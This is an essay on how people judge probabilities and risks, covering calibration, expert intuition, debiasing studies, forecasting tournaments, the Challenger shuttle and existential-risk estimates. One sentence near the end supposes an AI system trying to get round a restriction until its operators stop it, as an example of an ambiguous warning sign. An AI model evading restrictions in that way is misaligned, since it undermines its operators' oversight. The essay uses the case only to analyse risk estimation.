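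Here c is how often the event happens overall, r is a stated probability, and f is how often the event happens when the forecaster states r. The term c(1 − c) depends only on the events. The average of (r − f)² is the calibration error. The average of (f − c)², called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, and his score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A colleague says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains exactly that often in each case. She is equally well calibrated, but her forecasts, unlike his, help people decide when to take an umbrella because they separate the wetter days from the drier ones. Her resolution is 0.12, so her score is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.

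Somebody can also be poorly calibrated without having judged badly. An engineer may give each of ten identical pumps a 10% chance of failing this winter because she thinks there is a 10% chance of a design flaw that would break them all. Either no pump fails or all ten do, so her estimates will look miscalibrated even if her reasoning is perfect. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a coherent judge who doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. If she learns each outcome before making the next estimate, she can always expect to be calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the usual findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but doubted whether calibration was worth training for.

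### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how professionals such as fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. He and Kahneman expected to disagree about experts but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) adopts Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. An expert's intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn them.

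Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infection causes early symptoms that they can notice, and they see many babies and soon find out which ones became ill. Researchers found that some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but the researchers identified the signs they were using by asking them about particular cases. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Other hospitals later used the signs to teach new nurses.

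Long-range political forecasting fails the test of regularity. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts of political and economic events for many years and found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible because unforeseeable chance events can change the course of history. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

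Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) point out in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that weather forecasters don't have this problem, because a forecast can't change the weather.

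People must also pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but when Wagenaar and Keren asked them how often certain hands occur, their answers were no better calibrated than other people's. Wright and colleagues report that Wagenaar and Keren attributed this to a lack of interest. A dealer has no reason to estimate these frequencies, whereas a forecaster must publish a number every day and hears from the public when it is wrong.

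The two conditions apply to tasks, so the same person can be an expert in one part of her job and not in another. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The expert herself may not notice the difference. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

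Experts have a generally disappointing record in judging risks to the public. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared how experts and lay people judged the likelihood of hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. But few of those experts can have had anything like a forecaster's daily feedback, so the finding doesn't show that expertise is useless in assessing hazards.

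### Testing national risk analysts

Governments rely on national risk analysts when they plan for floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 71 of these analysts at a conference in autumn 2022. All had contributed to the five-yearly risk assessment of one unnamed European country, and they made up more than half of its national risk analysts. The comparison group was 118 students in risk-related master's programmes. Fifty-six analysts and 116 students gave valid answers both before and after the training. Several analysts dropped out because they could attend only one session.

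The questionnaires measured confirmation bias with two kinds of problem. One was the card task that the Nairobi students also did, and the other asked people to find a cause. For instance, someone bakes a cake with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients, and it turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, she should replace the honey and keep everything else the same. People with a confirmation bias tend to keep the honey. Some of the problems were everyday ones like this, and others concerned risks such as floods and terrorism. Each person's score, from 0 to 1, was the share of their answers that showed the bias.

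The training took about 40 minutes. After a short lecture on biases, participants worked in a group on *Carter Racing*, a business-school case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They then answered a second questionnaire with new problems of a similar kind. Half of the participants received the two questionnaires in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty could not explain an improvement.

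Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students. The researchers had predicted this for problems about risk, but the analysts' advantage was about as large on everyday problems. Training reduced the bias by a similar amount in both groups. Both effects were between medium and large by the usual conventions, with a partial eta squared of 0.13 for the difference between analysts and students and 0.11 for the training. But even after the training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than 35% of the problems on average, and students to more than 45%.

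The analysts' bias blind spot, however, did not differ significantly from the other group's. Both groups averaged about 1 on a scale from −6 to 6, where 0 means no blind spot. The training reduced the blind spot slightly. People who thought themselves less biased than average were just as prone to confirmation bias as others, and those whose blind spot shrank most were not the ones whose confirmation bias shrank most.

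The study had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the problems. Participants had also just heard a lecture about the errors the researchers were looking for. The second questionnaire came immediately after the training, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted once the analysts returned to work.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues interpret the difference between the groups as evidence that experience and expertise reduce bias more broadly than psychologists had thought. Selection could also explain it. A government ministry chose the analysts, and people who already like to look for contrary evidence may be more likely to become risk analysts or stay in the job. The analysts were also twenty years older on average, more educated, and more likely to know about cognitive biases already (47% against 10%). The difference between the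 groups remained when the researchers adjusted for these factors, but nobody measured how the analysts reasoned before they became analysts.

Two of the study's results fit selection at least as well as experience. First, if years of assessing risks had taught the analysts to reason better, their advantage might be largest on problems about risk, but there was no sign of this. Second, people with more work experience were not significantly less biased once the analysis accounted for the other differences. The second result isn't decisive, because nearly all the experienced participants were analysts, and a small sample can hardly separate the effect of experience from that of being an analyst. To tell selection from experience, researchers would have to test the same people at the start of their careers and again years later.

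The study did not measure the accuracy of the analysts' forecasts, and someone who is good at card puzzles can still misjudge the chance of a flood. The puzzles were a fairly rough measure even of confirmation bias. People's scores on the everyday problems correlated only weakly with their scores on the risk problems (r = 0.19), so either the scores were very noisy or people who avoid the bias in one subject often fall for it in another.

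### Does training last?

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reported two earlier experiments that followed people for longer and compared a computer game with an instructional video. One covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their circumstances. The other covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and people's assumption that others think as they do.

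In the game about confirmation bias, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. She has to make decisions that tempt her to look only for evidence that supports her theory. After each episode, experts explain the biases. The player sees how biased her decisions were and practises on new problems.

*Debiasing Decisions* found that training reduced people's biases but did not remove them. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced each by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training had not covered. The games may have worked better because they gave personal feedback and practice, or because they held people's attention for longer.

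All of these tests asked people directly for the kind of judgement they had just learned to improve. Kahneman suspected that trained people recognise a bias when prompted but otherwise forget about it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, therefore tested graduate business students without telling them. The students played the detective game at some point during a period of about three weeks. They also had to solve a version of *Carter Racing* in an ordinary course with a different teacher, and nobody mentioned a connection. Some happened to play the game before the case and others after it, so the second group served as an untrained control.

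The student leads a racing team and must decide whether to enter a race or withdraw at a large, certain cost. The story and the prize money favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. Anyone who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in weather as cold as it is on race day.

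In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 untrained students wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The training therefore reduced the share of wrong decisions by 13 percentage points, or 19%, but most trained students still made the wrong choice. (The paper gives the reduction as 29%, but 19% fits its figures and appears in the journal's online abstract.)

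The students chose when to play the game, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, although the game itself might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for the students' marks, and the effect remained. They also looked at only the 50 students who did the game and the case within a day of each other, because people who signed up at nearly the same time should be similar. Half of those who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. This makes selection a less likely explanation, though the group was small.

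The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Among students who had played the game 11 days earlier, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had played it six or seven weeks earlier. This difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 students, and the 9-point difference between that group and the untrained group could also easily be due to chance.

It's also unclear what the training changed. Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing, 1.5 on average instead of 2.1, but not significantly more arguments against it. They paid no more attention to the temperature than untrained students did, and they were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, but people can become more cautious without reporting less confidence. Withdrawing was the right answer in this case, so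 a student who had only become suspicious of tempting plans would have looked like a better reasoner. Testing students on a second case, in which the evidence favoured racing, would distinguish better reasoning from greater caution.

### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on whether training improves accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a particular leader losing office by a certain date. Most questions closed within months, so forecasters learned how accurate they had been, which was rarely possible with the long-range forecasts in Tetlock's earlier research.

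The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The course took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from base rates and combine several estimates. In 2016 Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague reported that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were between 6% and 11% better than the control group's in each of the four years. This is much stronger evidence than a questionnaire can provide, because people forecast real events over many months. But the gain is modest. Improving a Brier score by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, is like giving 58% instead of 55% to something that then happens.

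The project also assigned some volunteers to teams, whose members could share information and question one another's reasoning. In 2014 Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues estimated that forecasters who worked in teams or traded in prediction markets did about 10% better than those who worked alone. The largest gain came from the way the project combined the forecasts, and it did not require any individual forecaster to judge better. Statistical methods that, for example, gave more weight to people with a good record did about 35% better than a simple average.

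They attributed an advantage of about 10% over rival research teams to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. This estimate and the others use different baselines, so adding them up wouldn't show what share of the project's success came from selection. At the end of each year, the project also selected the most accurate 2% or so of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. About 70% of them kept that status the following year. If they had just been lucky, nearly all would have lost it.

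The superforecasters' success shows that some people are consistently much better than others at this kind of forecasting. It's weaker evidence about what an ordinary person could learn, because they had already done well before the project put them together. Afterwards they had excellent colleagues and a reputation to defend, so their later lead reflects both selection and better working conditions. To separate the two, the project would have had to leave a random half of the best forecasters where they were.

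Forecasters can also score better without becoming less biased. Ville Satopää, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague analysed the tournament data in 2021 to see whether forecasters had improved by reducing bias, reducing noise or using more of the relevant information. They found that reducing noise contributed consistently to the benefits of training, teamwork and selection. A course intended to correct biases may therefore help people partly by making their answers less erratic.

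### Removed, reduced or only recognised

An error can disappear, shrink, or remain even though people know about it. The evidence differs from one bias to another:

| Error | What happened to it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Almost removed | Weather forecasters, on rain and snow |
| | Reduced | Students after feedback on their calibration |
| Confirmation bias | Reduced | Risk analysts and students after training |
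| Anchoring | Reduced | People who played a game or watched a video |
| Bias blind spot | Reduced, in risk analysts only slightly | The same analysts and students; people who played a game or watched a video |
| Insensitivity to difficulty | Recognised but not removed | Academic experts on confidence |

None of these studies shows that general training removes a bias altogether. The evidence from weather forecasters comes closest, but their skill may not extend beyond the weather. That evidence also does not come from a controlled experiment, although Murphy attributed the forecasters' good calibration in the late 1960s partly to their years of experience with probabilities.

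The improvement from calibration training can be narrow. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people repeated feedback on how their confidence compared with their accuracy. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training on some of the tasks.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports how some of these trained people did on the same 500-question test as the eight academic experts. Three months to a year after training, the trained people's average confidence was only 3 percentage points below their accuracy. Untrained people were 6 points overconfident. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, overcorrected and were 7 points underconfident.

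The trained group may have done well only because the test happened to be about as hard as the questions they had trained on. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff checked this by comparing easy questions with hard ones. If accuracy rises by 10 points from hard questions to easy ones, confidence should also rise by 10. It rose by about 4 points in the untrained group and only 3 in the trained group. The experts did better, at 6 points. When the experts said they were guessing on an easy question, they were right 59% of the time.

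The experts knew about this error, and some had helped discover it. They thought it would be hard to overcome, because a question seems easy to someone exactly when she feels sure of the answer. To adjust her confidence to the question's difficulty, she would need some other sign of how hard it is.

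## Are rare and unprecedented risks a special case?

Weather forecasters find out every day whether their forecasts were right, and they often see rain. Someone who judges the safety of dams or nuclear reactors may work for decades without seeing the event she is supposed to predict. Practice may then increase her confidence but not her accuracy.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a type of machine has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident each year. Her records cover 100 machines for one year, and none had an accident. The probability of such a record is

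0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 if the risk is 1%

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90 if the risk is 0.1%

So the accident-free record favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1. If she first thought the two figures equally likely, she should now be 71% sure of the lower one. She would need about 330 machines without an accident to reach odds of 20 to 1. To tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% with the same confidence, she would need about 3,300.

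Scoring her forecasts would hardly help. If the true risk is 1%, her expected Brier score is 0.0099 when she says 1% and 0.0100 when she says zero. She would have to make a great many forecasts before anyone could tell from the scores that zero was the worse answer.

A clean record also tends to feel more reassuring than it should. Slovic and colleagues point out that drivers who speed and follow too closely make trip after trip without a crash, and take this as proof of their skill. They also report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically did not calculate the probability of failure. An engineer who had filled twenty dams would have had a 94% chance of never seeing one fail. Similarly, in the sampling model, twenty imagined cases usually include no 1% event.

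Rare disasters therefore don't give people an adequate opportunity to learn, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) add in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### The shuttle's record

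In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, and everyone on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, described an enormous disagreement about the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. (The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* quotes a NASA official who gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000.)

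The shuttle had already flown 24 times without a loss. The probability of such a run was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right, so the record favoured the managers by less than 1.3 to 1.

NASA's safety office later recalculated the risks of the early flights using what it had learned from thirty years of flying. *Shuttle Risk Progression* outlines the method. The news site collectSPACE reported that the recalculated risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. If those figures are right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 7%. But the full record of 24 successes and then a loss is about as likely on these figures as on the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, so even after the accident, nobody could have told a 1% risk from a 10% risk just by counting flights.

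But NASA had more evidence than the number of flights. Its range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 1. Feynman said it was unclear whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it should be.

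There had also been near failures on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so the crack shows that the design has failed, not that it has a safety margin.

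Near failures can support a risk estimate before any disaster has happened, as Feynman showed with the shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise would be 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had estimated 1 in 300, and their managers claimed 1 in 100,000.

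Feynman suggested that managers either wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) also blames NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis. These are organisational faults. With ordinary human minds and few flights to learn from, the engineers still came within about a factor of ten of the later estimate, while the managers' figure was out by a factor of ten thousand.

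### Do familiar biases distort judgements of catastrophe?

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the errors psychologists find in the laboratory also affect people who assess threats to humanity. His chapter covers catastrophes of all kinds, but its evidence comes mostly from research on smaller risks.

One of his main examples is a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others, in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. They mostly knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They also thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many.

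Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. Both papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. People's estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths each paper reported (0.89 and 0.85), after allowing for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues warn that this correlation doesn't prove that newspapers mislead people, because readers' interests also influence what newspapers print.

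Researchers still dispute the cause of these errors. In 2005 Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested several explanations and found that two did about equally well. The first is that people estimate risks by recalling deaths among those they know. The second is that people have a fairly good sense of the true frequencies but pull every estimate towards the average. The second would lead people to overestimate rare causes of death even if newspapers covered each cause in exact proportion to the number of deaths.

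Yudkowsky's evidence on floods has held up better. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates observed that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they have experienced as the worst that can happen. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and fall as memories fade. The economist Justin Gallagher found the same pattern in American flood insurance in 2014. Protection against small disasters can also make large ones worse. Yudkowsky cites 1978 research finding that dams and levees make floods rarer but increase the average yearly damage, because people who feel safe take fewer precautions.

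He infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever experienced one. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the data. Flood-plain residents used a small flood as their upper limit, whereas people judging the risk of extinction have no past human extinction to use as a limit.

Scope neglect is the tendency to respond almost equally to harms that differ greatly in size. It concerns severity rather than probability. In a 1993 survey, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, people offered only four times as much to remove the risk from chlorinated drinking water when the stated risk was 600 times as high. At that rate, a tenfold increase in deaths raises the payment by about 65%.

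Economists have disputed the bird study in particular. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the population, ranging from much less than 1% to about 2%, so the three harms may all have seemed small. When Richard Carson reviewed such surveys in 1997, he found that most of them showed some response to size, so people probably don't ignore size altogether. Budgets also limit their answers, since a person who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 for 200,000. But budgets don't explain the drinking-water result, where the largest average payment was about $15.

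Overconfidence matters more for rare risks because it affects the extreme probabilities people attach to them. Participants in a follow-up to the 1978 study said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which justifies odds of only 9 to 1. Yudkowsky suggests that an expert's "million to one" should probably be read as about 20 to 1, though he calls the conversion inexact. He exempts probabilities based on death records or a well-tested model, such as the chance of winning a lottery.

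Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". One group saw a version with three branches left out, including the ignition system. That group's estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. A safety analyst who lists the known routes to a disaster that has never happened may likewise not notice that the most dangerous route is missing.

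Yudkowsky said that these results were robust and that researchers had already tried the obvious ways of making them go away. This is fair for anchoring, which persisted in Nairobi even when a month's income was at stake, but too strong for the Linda problem, where most of the error disappears when people are asked for counts. He also acknowledged that there were no experiments yet on the psychology of existential risk. He warned against treating a charge of bias as a refutation, since psychology cannot establish how often asteroids hit the Earth.

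### Biases that inflate a risk

Some of the biases Yudkowsky lists make people worry too much. In one experiment, business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. They offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home but $7.44 to cover the whole trip, including that flight. The more specific danger was easier to picture, so it seemed more likely.

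Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) extend Yudkowsky's argument to advanced AI, and many of their examples describe biases that can distort judgement in either direction. Someone may overestimate the danger just after watching a film about killer robots, or underestimate it after watching a cheerful film about AI. Repetition can make a claim seem true whatever the evidence, whether it is a headline about extinction or a company's assurance that its products are safe. A person who ignores how often similar projects have succeeded may expect AI to reach a milestone too early or too late.

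Their paper reviews the literature and reports no experiment. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI safety and dropped those with weaker evidence or no convincing example. They then proposed studies to test whether the rest affect people's views of AI as predicted. Until someone measures the size of these effects, a list of biases can't show whether people fear AI too much or too little.

### Experts against superforecasters

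*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months and four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

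The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others.

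Months of discussion hardly changed the participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' theorem, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

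There are also simpler explanations. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement complained that written exchanges were slow and the notes hard to follow. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the argument. Another commenter pointed out that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts may also have been unusual to begin with, since 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks very seriously.

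The organisers also surveyed the public, and found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the Institute thought the format would have affected the tournament's participants less, because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. Nobody had tested this, and even a much smaller effect could be larger than the gap between 6% and 1%.

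By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three standard AI tests and in a mathematics competition for school students.

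| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General progress in AI would produce all four surprises together, just as one design flaw could break all ten of the engineer's pumps, so on their own they are weak evidence of a bias. However, the error seems to have continued. In 2026 the Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent results on AI tests suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters don't underestimate all technology, since the tournament's participants expected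 cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

Underestimating AI progress is also different from underestimating the danger of AI. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the near-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so the scores don't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are right about extinction.

Most individuals did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But such a rule is no guide to extinction, because it would be right every time until extinction happened.

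### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes try to avoid relying on intuition by calculating the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that very small results from such calculations can't be taken at face value. A report can only give the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if flawed) × P(flawed)

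Suppose a careful report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same doubt would have barely changed it.

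A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Serious mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

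Their main example is the safety of particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State put one such risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

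The analysis did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see. But people can only look for this evidence on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same thing even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was still low, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

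The least certain number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If the reader in the first example sets it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total falls from 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that few people would know what value to choose. They consider the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless either, and reply that nobody knows how a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. For colliders, physicists had described possible mechanisms, including black holes and an unfamiliar form of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself.

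A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine at CERN, first argues that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. It then argues that if black holes were stable and could quickly consume the Earth, natural collisions would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Arguments from the same branch of physics may share a mistake, though. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), at a conference a physicist who co-wrote the study spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which seems more certainty than any argument could justify.

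Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of 1 in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million.

### Which difficulties are human?

Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited memory would learn no more from the inspector's 100 machines than she does. Suppose one reasoner begins 90% sure that the risk is 1% rather than 0.1%, and another begins 10% sure. After seeing the clean record, the first is 78% sure and the second 4% sure. They still disagree almost as much as before, and neither has made a mistake. So the lasting disagreement in the tournament does not by itself show that people were biased. But the experts and superforecasters also had arguments to share, and one would expect good reasoners to learn something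 from those.

Doubt about one's own argument also applies to any judge that can make mistakes, including a computer program with a bug. Stating odds of a million to one without allowing for that doubt seems to be a human failing. Changing an estimate by a factor of a million because of a question's wording and treating an eroded seal as a sign of safety are human failings too. A perfect reasoner with the same data would do none of these things, and NASA's engineers show that people don't always do them.

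People can also usefully distinguish between small probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes a study of geopolitical forecasts by Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others, which found that rounding forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate. According to Friedman, the gain from precise numbers was especially large for very rare events. An organisation that only lets its staff call a risk "low" or "very low" may therefore be discarding some of what they know.

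That study concerned kinds of event that had already happened in some country. For an unprecedented risk, a judge has to rely more on theory and on smaller events that might be warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the *Challenger* launch, argues that this is a difference of degree. The shuttle's engineers had no large trials either, and when doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to work with rough probabilities. But the engineers at least knew that the seals were not supposed to erode. With a new technology, people may not agree on what normal operation looks like. If an AI system tries to get round a restriction and its operators stop it, people may disagree about whether this was a near failure or proof that the safeguards work. The answer depends partly on how dangerous such systems are, which is what they were trying to estimate.

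## Can groups, rules and machines do what one person cannot?

Few people who judge a serious risk have to do it alone. An engineer who can't tell whether an eroded seal is a warning can ask colleagues, look up earlier failures or run a model. So a limit on one person's unaided judgement is not necessarily a limit on human risk assessment. How much such help improves her judgement depends on the kind of error she would have made without it.

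The formula behind Gigerenzer and Brighton's defence of simple rules also applies to groups:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Suppose the true chance that a dam needs repairs this year is 0.30. Engineers put it at 0.40 on average, so they share a bias of 0.10, and their individual estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.20. Then

one engineer: 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05

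average of 25 engineers: 0.10² + 0.20² / 25 = 0.0116

Averaging removes 96% of the noise variance and none of the shared bias. The average of a thousand engineers' estimates would still have an error of just over 0.01.

The calculation assumes that the engineers' noise is independent. If they trained at the same school and read the same report, their errors will partly coincide. If the correlation between any two engineers' noise is 0.3, the average of 25 engineers has an error of about 0.023, roughly the same as the average of three independent ones. Biases that differ from person to person, however, can cancel. If half the engineers lean 0.10 too high and the other half 0.10 too low, their average has no bias. Adding someone who thinks differently therefore often helps more than adding someone slightly more accurate.

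How a group combines its estimates also matters. Taking the median limits the effect of a few wild answers, but when a risk is rare, those may be the only answers that account for the danger. If most people imagine so few cases that they call a 1% risk zero, the median is zero too.

### Formulas against clinicians

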